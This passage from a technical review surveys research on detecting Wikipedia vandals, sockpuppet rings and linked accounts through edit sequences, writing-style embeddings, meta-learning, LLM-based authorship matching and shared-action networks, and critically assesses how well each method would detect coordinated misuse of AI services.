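Solorio and colleagues' finding that writing style helps to link accounts is the result least weakened by these objections, though the effect is modest. Their first sample included real accusations that had been rejected, and they took the features from the accounts' own comments rather than from anyone's reaction to them. Sakib and Spezzano's first-edit result also avoids the problem of account age, since every account has a first edit and a block can come only later. Leakage may still inflate that result if one operator's accounts tend to start in the same way.

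Combining style and activity features moderately improves results on matched accounts. With both, Mielinytė and Ross's random forest found 77.6% of sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 23% of genuine editors. It still performed fairly well on new topics, though the false positive rate rose to 27%.

New time periods were a much bigger problem. A classifier trained on contributions made before 2016 and tested on accounts active later wrongly flagged 54% of genuine editors. Some of these errors occurred because the training accounts' histories were cut off at the start of 2016. With complete histories the figure was 37%, still well above 23%. A neural language model trained on the same comments did far better, so old data alone doesn't make detection impossible. But a team that relied on hand-chosen features would have to keep retraining its classifier on newly confirmed cases.

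For an AI company, the most important missing test is on entirely new operators. A researcher could run it on Wikipedia by placing each sockpuppet group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The test set would also need realistic numbers of genuine newcomers and rejected suspects, and each account's features would have to use only its activity before someone first reported it.

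## Experiments with embeddings learned from sequences of edits

The classifiers in the previous section used only features that researchers had chosen. A neural network can instead process an account's edits in order and learn from labelled examples which patterns matter. On Wikipedia, researchers have mostly used such networks to flag vandals (people who deliberately damage articles) rather than sockpuppets. The networks do this well when they have thousands of past cases to learn from and a record of which edits somebody has already undone. One research group also argued that these networks can reveal vandals who work together, but the evidence is weak.

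### Pairs of consecutive edits

In *VEWS*, Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015) built a "vandal early warning system" that still relied on hand-made features but took them from the order of a user's edits. Their dataset contains 17,027 accounts that registered between January 2013 and July 2014 and that administrators blocked for vandalism in the same period, plus a random sample of 16,549 other accounts registered in those months. Many of the later studies in this section reuse this dataset.

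For each pair of consecutive edits, VEWS records how much time passed, whether the user had edited the second page before, how many hyperlinks separate the two pages, and whether they share a category. It also records whether the second page is an ordinary article or a "meta-page", such as a discussion page.

The researchers turned these pairs into features in two ways. They picked out 11 patterns that were much more common in one group than in the other, such as editing the same discussion page twice within three minutes. They also sorted the pairs into 60 types and calculated how often each user moved from one type to another. That gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 numbers per user, most of them zero, which a neural network compressed to 400. Adding this compressed list, a simple user embedding, to the 11 patterns raised the share of users classified correctly only from 86.6% to 87.8%.

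Much of this accuracy came from whether a user's first edit was on a meta-page, which was true of 65% of benign users and only 10% of vandals. A program that used only this fact would classify 77.4% of users correctly. Well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia often start on a discussion page or a page about themselves, and AI services have no obvious equivalent.

The researchers left reversals out of VEWS because a reversal means that somebody has already noticed the damage. Including them raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. The researchers also compared VEWS with ClueBot NG, a bot that scores edits to Wikipedia and undoes the worst. Treating every user whom the bot had reverted at least once as a vandal gave an accuracy of 71.4%. VEWS also flagged vandals earlier, after 2.13 edits on average, compared with 3.78 for ClueBot NG.

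### How the multi-source LSTM works

In *Wikipedia Vandal Early Detection*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2017) dropped the hand-made features and trained a network to produce the user embedding. Their model is built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time. After each item, an LSTM updates a list of numbers called its hidden state, using the item and the previous state. Gates control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds. In this model the hidden state has 32 numbers, regardless of how many edits the LSTM has processed.

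The model is "multi-source" because it has three LSTMs, one for each aspect of an edit:

- **Page title.** The program replaces each word of the title with a ready-made list of 50 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists, and averages them.
- **Page categories.** The program treats the words in the category names in the same way.
- **Reversal status.** This input records whether a bot has undone the edit.

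Each LSTM ends with its own hidden state, which we can call h₁, h₂ and h₃. The model combines them by a technique called attention, which calculates how much weight each one should get:

zₘ = tanh(W hₘ)

αₘ = exp(u · zₘ) / [exp(u · z₁) + exp(u · z₂) + exp(u · z₃)]

s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃

Here m is 1, 2 or 3. During training, the model learns W, a 32 × 32 table of numbers, and u, a list of 32 numbers. The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The product u · zₘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives one score for each aspect. The exponential function makes the scores positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights α add up to 1. The weighted sum s is the user embedding.

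Suppose the scores for one user are 2.0 for reversal status, 1.0 for titles and 0.5 for categories. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If the first entries of the three hidden states are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, the first entry of the embedding is 0.63 × 0.9 − 0.23 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.4 ≈ 0.58. The other 31 entries are computed with the same weights. Another user would get different weights, because the scores depend on the hidden states.

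A final layer converts the embedding into a probability that the user is a vandal, and the program flags users whose probability exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts all parts of the model together to make these probabilities match the labels. The trained model can update a user's embedding after every edit without reprocessing the whole history. This would suit an AI service, where an account may send thousands of requests.

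### How well it flags vandals

Yuan and colleagues used a version of the VEWS dataset with 17,105 vandals and 17,105 benign users. They removed all edits to discussion, user and project pages, reasoning that such edits do no damage. This also removed the best clue in VEWS, so the new model had a harder task in that respect.

They trained the model on 8,620 users from the first nine months and tested it on 10,418 users from the last ten. Splitting by date is a good choice because a working system also has to classify new users using data from earlier ones. But the two sets contain only 19,038 of the 34,210 users. Most of the missing users had probably never edited an article, and the results don't cover them.

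At a threshold of 0.5, precision was 88.35% and recall was 96.67%. Together with the published accuracy of 91.33%, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 15%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased precision to 93.13% but cut recall to 74.10%. Yuan and colleagues point out that VEWS reached only about 90% accuracy with reversals included. But that figure comes from a random split of the data and includes edits to meta-pages, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence that either method is better.

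The researchers then tested early detection by classifying 6,427 of the test users after every edit. At the same threshold, precision fell to 84.10%, and the program flagged about 97% of the vandals before administrators blocked them. Precision probably fell partly because each edit gave the program another chance to flag a benign user by mistake.

Vandals averaged about 3.5 edits before the block. This average may cover all of a vandal's edits or only those after the program's first alarm. In a later paper, the same group reports zero for a detector that raised no alarms, which suggests that the average counts only edits after the alarm. If so, an earlier block could have prevented three or four edits per vandal.

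The main reason for caution is that the network uses reversal status as an input. This has the same flaw as the revert rate in the previous section, because the network then partly reproduces ClueBot NG's decisions. Yuan and colleagues argue that ClueBot NG checks edits in real time, so a live system would have this information, which is a fair defense for Wikipedia. They did not report results without this input.

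Their later paper, *SAFE* (Zheng, Yuan and Wu, 2018), gives a hint of how such a version might perform. It compared several models on 1,759 Wikipedia users, using eight features such as the time between edits, but not reversals or page titles. Averaged over a user's first five edits, the multi-source LSTM was right only 55.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. It found 90% of the vandals, but its precision was 53%, so it also flagged most of the benign users. A support vector machine that averaged the features, and so ignored the order of the edits, was right 67.5% of the time.

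The sample was small and included only users with 12 to 20 edits, which leaves out vandals obvious enough to be blocked at once. Even so, the large gap between 91% and 55% suggests that the original result came more from the reversals and page titles than from the network's ability to handle sequences. An AI company should expect a figure closer to 55% than 91% for misuse in which each request looks harmless.

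### Do the clusters contain collaborators?

Yuan and colleagues also claimed that their embeddings can uncover "collaborative vandals", which would make them useful for group detection. They grouped the embeddings with DBSCAN, a method that starts a cluster at any point with at least a chosen minimum number of points within a chosen radius. It extends the cluster through neighbouring points that also meet this minimum, and leaves isolated points out. Users don't have to set the number of clusters in advance, which helps when the number of rings is unknown.

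They ran the method twice. In the second run the radius was zero, so every group consisted of users with exactly the same embedding.

| Settings | Groups with only vandals | Groups with only benign users | Mixed groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.05, minimum 3 | 139 | 46 | 26 | 211 |
| Radius 0, minimum 2 | 575 | 68 | 58 | 701 |

In the first run, the 139 vandal-only clusters held 502 vandals, an average of 3.6 each. Benign users formed much larger clusters, and nine of the mixed clusters contained 3,663 benign users. Yuan and colleagues concluded that vandals usually act in small gangs and that "every vandal vandalizes in its own way". The second explanation would produce small clusters even if no vandals worked together.

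Their best-known example is a group of eight accounts that edited the article "List of The X Factor finalists (U.S. season 2)" on 5 January 2013, all within 20 minutes (02:36:32 to 02:56:21). In another group, five accounts each edited the articles on two Japanese light novels, "Shakugan no Shana" and "The Familiar of Zero", one account after another, within about 15 minutes. Five strangers are unlikely to have done this independently.

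But the network had no data on when the edits took place, only titles, categories and reversals. The researchers found the suspicious timing when they examined the groups afterwards. Their third example has no such timing. Three accounts edited the article on Niels Bohr on 4 October 2013, 23 October 2013 and 8 January 2014. Yuan and colleagues thought it likely that one person or group controlled them, since administrators blocked all three after they edited the page. But every vandal in the dataset was blocked, so the blocks don't suggest a connection, and the accounts could have belonged to unrelated schoolchildren who had to read about Bohr.

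The model's design produces such groups. If two accounts each made one edit to the same article and a bot undid both edits, all three LSTMs receive identical inputs for the two accounts, so they produce identical hidden states, weights and embeddings. This happens whether the edits were minutes or months apart, and even if one inserted an insult and the other deleted a paragraph. Since vandals tend to have short histories and popular articles attract many of them, we should expect hundreds of these matches even if no two vandals had ever met. Benign users match in the same way. The largest group of identical embeddings contained 17 accounts, all of them benign, and the largest vandal group had 13.

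The fact that most groups contained only vandals is also weak evidence of coordination. The training labels marked users as "vandal" or "benign" but did not identify which accounts had the same operator. The network learned to separate vandals from benign users, so it would produce vandal-only groups whether or not the vandals were working together. To learn what one operator's accounts have in common, a network must be trained on examples of accounts with the same operator, as in the later work by Raszewski and De Kock.

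When users' embeddings were merely similar, the similarity was often in the topics they edited, which is poor evidence of a shared operator. One such pair of vandals had edited pages about Nintendo games, and another had edited pages about actors and other celebrities.

Yuan and colleagues had no list of true groups to check the clusters against, and they left a full evaluation for future work. Wikipedia's sockpuppet archive could supply such a list. A researcher could count how many pairs of accounts in each cluster belong to the same confirmed sockpuppet group, then compare the result with that of a simple search for accounts that edited the same page within 20 minutes of each other. That search needs no neural network and would have found both of the convincing examples above.

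### Training with few or no known vandals

The multi-source LSTM learned from thousands of confirmed vandals. In *One-Class Adversarial Nets for Fraud Detection*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2018) tested what happens with fewer, keeping 7,000 benign users in the training set and varying the number of vandals. With 1,000 vandals, the model's F1 was 0.90, as good as with 7,000. With 400, recall fell to 68%, and with 300 or fewer, the model flagged no vandals.

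The imbalance in the training data explains this failure. If 300 of 7,300 training users are vandals, a model that labels everyone benign is right 96% of the time, so training does little to correct it. Giving the rare cases more weight in training is a common remedy and might have helped here, but the researchers instead trained a new model, OCAN, on benign users alone.

OCAN first trains an LSTM to compress each benign user's history into an embedding of 200 numbers, from which a second LSTM can reconstruct the history. Another network then generates artificial embeddings in areas where there are few benign users, and a classifier learns to separate the real embeddings from the artificial ones. The classifier flags a vandal whose embedding falls in one of these sparse areas, although it was trained without any examples of vandals.

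OCAN correctly classified about 90% of 3,000 benign users and 3,000 vandals. In a test of early detection, its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.90 for a multi-source LSTM trained on 7,000 vandals. The learned embeddings also improved two of three older one-class methods. For example, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour method rose from 60% to 82% when they replaced the raw features. This is better evidence for the value of embeddings than the original study provides, because the inputs were otherwise the same. However, OCAN's four inputs included the reversal of edits and the use of meta-pages, so they too contained the strongest clues.

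The idea is attractive for an AI company that has plenty of ordinary traffic but few confirmed campaigns. But because it detects unusual behaviour, it can also flag many innocent customers, such as a university laboratory that sends a model 100,000 test questions in a weekend.

The researchers also ran DBSCAN on OCAN's embeddings, together with 3,000 of the artificial ones. Of the 3,000 vandals, 2,327 fell into a single cluster, whereas vandals from the same dataset had formed well over a hundred small "gangs" in the earlier study. The two studies used different inputs and a different radius, and these evidently determine how many groups appear, so an investigator cannot infer the number of operators from the number of clusters.

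In *Robust Fraud Detection via Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023), Vinay, Yuan and Wu set a harder test by leaving some kinds of vandal out of the training data. They sorted the vandals into three clusters by behaviour and trained their model, ConRo, on 4,486 benign users and only 80 vandals, with 70 from one cluster, 10 from another and none from the third. The test set had 1,000 benign users and 500 vandals from all three clusters.

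To prepare for unfamiliar vandals, ConRo generates artificial ones by adding λ times the embedding of one known vandal to (1 − λ) times the embedding of another. When λ is between 0 and 1, the result lies between the two. ConRo also uses values of λ from −4 to 4, which can place the artificial vandal far outside the known cases. It then discards any that fall among the benign users.

ConRo's AUROC was 79.5% and its F1 was 71.4%, compared with 50% for a program that flags everyone. It wrongly flagged 31.5% of the benign users. Vinay and colleagues explain that many benign users closely resembled the kinds of vandal missing from the training data. A rival method, Swan, wrongly flagged no one but had an F1 of only 57%. This experiment is the closest in this section to the situation of a company that has caught two campaigns and wants to recognise the next. It is still easier than the company's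 task in one respect, because sorting vandals by behaviour can leave accounts of the same operator in both the training and test data.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

A classifier that makes a new prediction after every edit can flag a user after the second edit, clear them after the third and flag them again after the fourth. SAFE avoids this by using survival analysis, the statistical method doctors use to estimate how long patients will live. Here it estimates how long a user will go before an administrator blocks them.

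After each edit, a recurrent network calculates a hazard rate, which is always positive and higher for more suspicious behaviour. The user's survival probability is the exponential of minus the sum of the hazard rates so far. If the hazard rates after three edits are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the survival probability falls from 0.90 to 0.67 to 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the user after the third edit, and no later edit can reverse the decision.

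The researchers also changed the training goal. A standard survival model is trained to predict the moment of the block, so it assigns a vandal a low hazard until then. SAFE is instead trained to predict that the block will come at some time before the recorded date, which raises the hazards from the beginning. On the 1,759 Wikipedia users mentioned above, its average accuracy over the first five edits was 76.4%, with a recall of 88% and a precision of 71%. This accuracy is modest, but SAFE achieved it without reversals, which makes it more relevant to AI services than the multi-source LSTM's 91%.

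The method would need changes for accounts with long histories. Because every hazard is positive, even a blameless user's survival probability shrinks with each event. With a hazard of 0.001 per request, the survival probability after 700 requests is exp(−0.7), or about 0.50. This problem doesn't arise for Wikipedia users with at most 20 edits. A company could restart the count every week, but that would also help a patient operator.

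### Networks that also embed the pages

All the models so far process each user separately. JODIE, which Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019) introduced in *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, gives every page an embedding as well. When a user edits a page, the model updates both:

u(new) = σ(W₁u + W₂p + W₃f + W₄Δ)

Here u is the user's old embedding, p is the page's current embedding, f describes the edit, and Δ is the time since the user's previous edit. The tables W₁ to W₄ are learned, and σ maps the results to the range from 0 to 1. A matching formula updates the page's embedding, so information can pass from one account to another through the pages they share. An account that edits an article just after several vandals will get a different embedding from one that made the same edit in a week without vandalism.

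JODIE learns mainly by predicting which page a user will edit next, a task that needs no labels. The test data were 157,474 edits that 8,227 users made in one month to Wikipedia's 1,000 most edited pages. JODIE's embeddings predicted bans with an AUROC of 83.1%, compared with 57.5% for a plain LSTM and 80.4% for the best competing model.

The advantage over the plain LSTM is large enough to take seriously. The lead over the runner-up may be due to chance, because the data contain only 217 bans. The test used the last fifth of the edits, so it would have included only about 43 bans if the bans were spread evenly over the edits. On an AI service, a developer would have to replace the shared pages with inferred topics or prompt templates.

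Researchers are still improving this kind of model. In *Forget Less, Generalize More*, Chang, Giurcaneanu and colleagues (2026) let the network learn how quickly the influence of past events should fade, so that it can handle both slow habits and sudden bursts. They report state-of-the-art results across 14 datasets.

### Transformers and language models

Newer models replace the LSTM with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) uses one transformer to turn the text of each edit into an embedding and another to combine a user's 20 most recent edits into a user embedding. Its Wikipedia sample had 397 vandals and 397 benign users, each with at least five edits.

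ROBAD had the best F1 of the six models tested, at 0.701. On a balanced sample, a program that flags everyone scores 0.667, so the improvement is very small. The published precision and recall imply that ROBAD wrongly flagged about half of the benign users. The other models included a recurrent network (0.658), an adaptation of a system Facebook uses to find malicious accounts (0.666) and a version of the language model BERT (0.582), none of which did better than flagging everyone.

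The small sample partly explains the weak result. Adding layers to ROBAD made it perform worse, which He and colleagues attribute to overfitting, or memorising the training examples. The five-edit requirement also excluded vandals whom administrators had blocked almost at once, who are presumably the easiest to recognise. Still, the result suggests that the text of edits is a poor substitute for reversals and page titles. ROBAD used only 30 words or word fragments from each edit, though, so text could be more informative in long requests to an AI model.

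Other researchers have applied transformers to single edits rather than whole accounts. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a study of vandalism on Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, traces this work from classifiers that used crude signs, such as the proportion of capital letters, to transformers that analyse how an edit changes the content. Such transformers could improve the reversal input, since they would score an edit immediately. They would not help with edits or requests that are harmless in themselves.

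The most recent approach needs no labelled examples. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) describes a system for finding employees who misuse their employer's computers. One language model turns each period of a user's activity into a set of risk scores between 0 and 1 (17 per period for one of the datasets). A second language model receives the scores in chronological order, 20 periods at a time, and labels each period as benign or malicious. According to its instructions, a low-risk period can still be malicious if high-risk periods surround it.

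A moderator could understand these scores far more easily than the entries of a learned embedding. A company could also write a new risk indicator as soon as it discovers a new kind of misuse, without waiting for hundreds of confirmed cases. But the system, like nearly all the models in this section, classifies one user at a time, so it could miss a forbidden task that several accounts split among them.

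## Experiments with little text from each operator

Different operators have little reason to share writing habits, as the style experiments suggested. A classifier trained on many rings together therefore gives little weight to any one operator's habits, even if those habits are the best clue to that operator's next account. Training a separate neural network for each operator would solve this, but one account rarely provides enough text to train one.

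Researchers have tried two ways to work with so little text. Meta-learning trains a model on many past cases so that it can adapt to a new case from a few examples. Metric learning trains an embedding that places texts by the same person close together, even if that person was not in the training data. Raszewski and De Kock combined the two to detect sockpuppets on Wikipedia.

### One accused account per case

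Raszewski and De Kock collected 23,610 investigations from the English Wikipedia (a table in their paper gives 23,160) and treated each one as a separate learning task. Investigators start a real case with an accused account, not a list of confirmed sockpuppets, so the researchers trained on the account with the most edits in each ring and tested whether the model could recognise edits by the ring's other accounts. Earlier studies had mixed a ring's accounts together in training, so if an operator had disguised some of them, the classifier had already been trained on examples of the disguise.

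For each sockpuppet edit, the researchers looked for two innocent edits to the same articles in the same period, so the topic was a much weaker clue. The model received only the page title and the edit comment, and the comments averaged 45 characters.

The researchers kept only investigations with at least ten edits by the main account, at least five by the others, and at least as many innocent edits as sockpuppet edits. Of the remaining 13,549 investigations, they used 12,194 to train the model and 1,355 to test it. The 43% they discarded probably include many of the cases with the least text. Still, the experiment comes close to the test on new operators that the studies of hand-chosen features lacked. It tests account linking, though, because the model needs one account from each ring before it can look for the rest.

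### The triplet loss

A ready-made language model, RoBERTa, first converts the title and comment into numbers. A smaller transformer turns these into an embedding of the edit, and this is the part that learns to tell authors apart. It learns from triplets: an edit by the main account (the anchor, a), another edit by the same account (p), and an edit by an innocent editor (n). The training procedure tries to reduce the triplet loss:

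L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and 0.2 is the margin by which the innocent edit n should be further from a than p is. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with a at (0, 0), p at (0.3, 0.4) and n at (0.6, 0). Then p is 0.5 from a, and n is 0.6 from a. The innocent edit is already further away, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training will pull p closer or push n away. If the distances become 0.4 and 0.7, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

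The anchor is always a sockpuppet edit, because the innocent edits come from many people and their embeddings need not be close together. A second network then learns to classify each edit, from its embedding, as the operator's or someone else's.

### The Reptile update

With so few edits to learn from, the result depends heavily on the transformer's starting point. Reptile is a meta-learning method that looks for a good one. Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the transformer. Reptile copies θ, trains the copy on one past investigation for five small steps to get θ′, and then moves the original a fifth of the way towards the copy:

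θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ)

Reptile then repeats this with another investigation. Suppose one of the numbers in θ is 1.0 and the five steps raise a copy of it to 1.5. Reptile stores 1.1. If the next investigation lowers the copy from 1.1 to 0.6, the stored number returns to 1.0. Changes that suit only one operator therefore tend to cancel out, while changes that help with many operators add up. Training went through the practice investigations five times. In each new case, the model starts from the final θ and adjusts it to the accused account.

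The researchers compared this with ordinary pre-training, which trains a single model on all the practice investigations combined, then adjusts it to the new case. They also tested a model that had not been trained on other rings.

| Preparation | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.33% | 59.72% | 69.88% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 62.74% | 51.45% | 74.76% |
| Reptile | 78.98% | 69.43% | 70.81% |

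Ordinary pre-training gave a worse AUROC than no preparation, which Raszewski and De Kock had not expected. The result fits the suspicion that a general idea of how sockpuppets write is misleading when the task is to recognise one particular operator. However, they describe tuning the settings for Reptile but not for pre-training, so some of the gap may come from the difference in tuning.

Recall was almost the same with Reptile as with no preparation, so the benefit was mostly fewer false accusations. The published averages imply that the Reptile version still wrongly attributed between 16% and 19% of innocent edits to the operator.

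Reptile still improved results in the investigations with the least text. In investigations with 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits, the AUROC was 79.37% with Reptile and 66.65% without preparation. In those with 50 or more, it was 78.60% and 68.73%, respectively. More examples evidently did not help the Reptile version, which suggests that the comments themselves limited its performance.

### Empty and conventional comments

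About 24% of the edits in the dataset have no comment, and sockpuppets made 64% of these. Since sockpuppets made only about a third of all edits, almost half of their edits must lack a comment, compared with about 13% of edits by innocent users. (Raszewski and De Kock give 15.56% and 8.89%, but these appear to be shares of all edits, rather than of each group's edits.) A rule that flagged every edit without a comment would therefore have an AUROC of about 66%, nearly as high as that of the model without preparation. The models may be partly detecting missing comments.

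An operator's commenting habit is little help when innocent editors of the same articles share it. One ring usually left the comment empty, and Reptile raised the AUROC only from 52% to 54%. Another ring's comments were typically just the name of the section edited, as many innocent editors' comments are, and the AUROC rose from 58% to 61%. In both cases, the model grouped the operator's edits together but put many innocent edits among them. In two more successful cases, Reptile raised the AUROC from 62% to 83% and from 69% to 91%.

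Raszewski and De Kock suggest adding the text that each edit changed, so that the model would have text to use when the comment is blank. An AI service always has the text of the request, but many customers write "fix this bug", and such requests would cause the same problem as a comment that contains only a section name.

The researchers conclude that their model cannot replace human investigators, but they think it could add evidence to an open case or prompt someone to start one. They warn that it could expose people who keep a second account for their own safety. They did not test it on comments rewritten by AI. All their scores are for single edits, whereas an investigator has to judge a whole account. Combining many edits should make that judgement easier.

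### Learning from account names

Reptile needed thousands of solved investigations, which an AI company is unlikely to have. Andrews and Bishop (2019) needed none in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, because they used account names as labels. They trained a network to treat two batches of posts from one Reddit account as the work of the same person, and batches from different accounts as the work of different people. Some of these labels are wrong because people have second accounts, but neural networks tolerate a small number of wrong labels. An AI company could split up its customers' histories and train on them in the same way, without needing any confirmed sockpuppets.

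The network turns 16 posts into one user embedding, using each post's text, hour of day and subreddit (the topical forum where it appeared). Andrews and Bishop tested it by taking 16 posts a user made in the first half of a month and ranking 111,396 accounts by how similar their posts from the second half were to those 16. The right account ranked first 44% of the time and in the top eight 65% of the time.

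Topic, judged only by the list of subreddits, was as useful as text. With either one alone, the right account came first 15% of the time. On Twitter, which has no subreddits, the right account came first 7.8% of the time among 169,663 accounts. The Twitter test was also harder because the researchers had as little as 1% of all tweets and so missed most of what each user wrote.

Andrews and Bishop also tested a text-only version, trained on Reddit, on pairs of accounts from the Wikipedia investigations that Solorio and colleagues had collected. After some adjustment on Wikipedia cases, it was right about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the better of two versions of the language model BERT. The test set had only 54 cases, so the difference is about four cases. This is only weak evidence that an embedding trained on one site can be useful on another.

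In *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking* (2021), Khan, Fleming and colleagues trained a similar network with the triplet loss on 300 million Reddit posts by a million accounts. In a ranking test like Andrews and Bishop's, the right account was among the top four 42% of the time with 8 posts, 59% with 12 and 70% with 16. A version that embedded each post separately and averaged the results reached only 40% with 16 posts, so processing the posts together matters.

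*PersonalBench* (2026) found a similar effect in blog posts, using LUAR, an embedding also trained on Reddit. LUAR's AUROC for telling same-author pairs from others was 76% with single posts and 96% with five posts combined.

Khan and colleagues designed a second test to resemble ban evasion. They compared 100 known accounts, using 100 posts from each, with 5,000 later accounts, using four posts from each. All the posts in a test came from one subreddit, which removed the easiest clue, differences between subreddits. Their program had an equal error rate of 13.2%, compared with 24.7% for Andrews and Bishop's network. The equal error rate is the false positive rate at the threshold where a program misses the same percentage of true links.

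Of the 500,000 pairs, only 100 are true links. At the threshold that gives an error rate of 13.2%, the program would find about 87 of the true links and report about 66,000 false ones. A moderator would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the program would then miss many more banned users.

### Language models with a shortlist

Large language models can compare two accounts' writing directly, without special training. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave models 20 tweets by one user and asked whether further tweets were by the same person. GPT-4, by now an old model, had an average F1 of 0.845 and did equally well on tweets posted after its training ended. But half of the tweets in each test were by the same user, and the models didn't have to search a large pool. GPT-4's performance also varied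 by about 15 percentage points depending on which other people's tweets were used for comparison.

Comparing every pair in this way is impractical on a large service. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report would form about 288 million pairs. Most recent systems therefore use embeddings to make a shortlist and a slower model to examine it. Fairly small language models can produce the embeddings. In *AuthBench* (2026), models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had equal error rates of 8% to 13% on social media posts and 1% to 5% on research writing.

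*Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding texts that share an author but neither a topic nor a genre. A typical pair is a set of instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news article about an earthquake. A fine-tuned language model with 12 billion parameters picks the 100 documents most similar to a given text, and a second model compares each of them with that text.

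The right author was in the top eight for 48.3% of texts when there were 31,000 to 34,000 candidate documents, and for 68.4% when there were about 7,400. Documents in the larger pool were also longer, with a median of about 580 words compared with about 200, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of pool size. LUAR, which had done very well on blog posts, scored only 7.2% on the larger pool and 18.2% on the smaller one. Its success elsewhere was probably due in large part to people returning to their favourite subjects.

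This makes Agarwal and colleagues' result the most relevant in this section to a harmful task that one operator splits between accounts, where the parts may share only their author. It would not help if three people split the task or if a script wrote the requests.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on what people reveal about themselves. One language model summarises each account's posts, embeddings of the summaries produce a shortlist, and stronger models choose a candidate and check it. The program gives no answer when confidence in the match is too low. Lermen and colleagues used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the program found 45.1% of the matches, while embeddings alone found 4.4%.

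Increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates reduced recall at 90% precision only moderately, from 68.3% to 55.2%. With embeddings alone, recall fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. The account holders had publicly linked their two profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably less careful than someone with a secret account.

People who reveal less are harder to match. Lermen and colleagues split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles per user and gave the program only the films and the opinions. At 90% precision, it found 8.5% of the matches. It found 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. An operator whose accounts send only impersonal requests would be closer to the users with one film in common.

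In all these tests every account had a true match in the pool, which is rare in practice. Lermen and colleagues calculated that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That precision requires the program to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts, too few to support the claim. Even if the program made no errors on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, and precision would then be under 2%.

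In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. With no list of candidates and no web access, the model named the right user for 69% of the comments, using its memory of training data. Claude Opus 5.5, tested in the same study, named none of the accounts that had not posted in the subreddit before. A new sockpuppet has no public history for a model to remember, although the model might recognise its operator from an older account.

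### Linking conversations with AI models

Only one of these studies used requests to AI models. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could recognise customers who switch to a service that hides their identity, which is technically the same problem as linking a new account to an old one. They turned each conversation into an embedding and looked for the most similar conversation by a known user.

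The researchers set the threshold so that the program wrongly matched at least one conversation for 10% of the users it had no earlier record of. At that threshold, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 people who used coding assistants, but for at most about 10% of the 500 to 1,500 people in a general chat dataset. The higher rate for coding may be largely due to the small number of people and to programmers returning to the same project, even though the researchers removed file paths and project names.

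The task is difficult partly because the median chat conversation contained only 45 words from the user, compared with several hundred words per text in older collections of news and blog posts. The chat data also identified people only by a scrambled IP address and browser details, so someone with two devices counted as two people, which could make the program look worse than it was.

Before the test, Pham and colleagues deleted chats that began or ended with the same 50 characters as another user's chat, because most of them came from bots. This was reasonable for a study of privacy, but it also removed the kind of repeated text that a distillation campaign tends to produce across many accounts. The low score on the chat dataset therefore applies to ordinary people typing their own questions, and scripted accounts may be much easier to link.

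## Group detection from shared targets and timing on working platforms

People who divide a task may write differently, so comparing their texts may not link their accounts. Group detection can instead look for accounts that repeatedly act on the same thing at about the same time. Facebook used this method to find about two million malicious accounts in August 2013, and its staff found very few errors among the accounts they checked. But Facebook's program reported only large groups, and many of the accounts belonged to real people whose computers or passwords attackers had compromised.

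### Networks of shared actions

The program first lists what each account did and when. On Wikipedia, an entry could be a page and an hour, such as "Niels Bohr, 4 October, 14:00 to 15:00". The overlap between two accounts, called Jaccard similarity, is the number of entries they share divided by the number of different entries across both lists. If one account has 10 entries, the other has 12, and 6 appear on both lists, there are 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 different entries, so the overlap is 6/16, or 0.375.

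Whether 0.375 is suspicious depends on the pages. Six coincidences would be hard to explain by chance on articles that nobody else edited that week, but they would be very weak evidence of coordination if they were on an article about an election during the night of the count.

A simple correction weights each entry by log₁₀(N/n), where N is the number of active accounts and n is the number that share the entry. Suppose the site has 10,000 active accounts, and the 10 entries that appear on only one of our two lists appear on no other account's list. Each of those 10 weighs log₁₀(10,000) = 4, for a total of 40. If only our two accounts share the other six entries, each of the six weighs about 3.7, and the weighted overlap is 22.2/62.2 ≈ 0.36. If 1,000 accounts share each of the six, each weighs 1, and the overlap falls to 6/46 ≈ 0.13. If every account shares them, their weight and the overlap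 are both zero.

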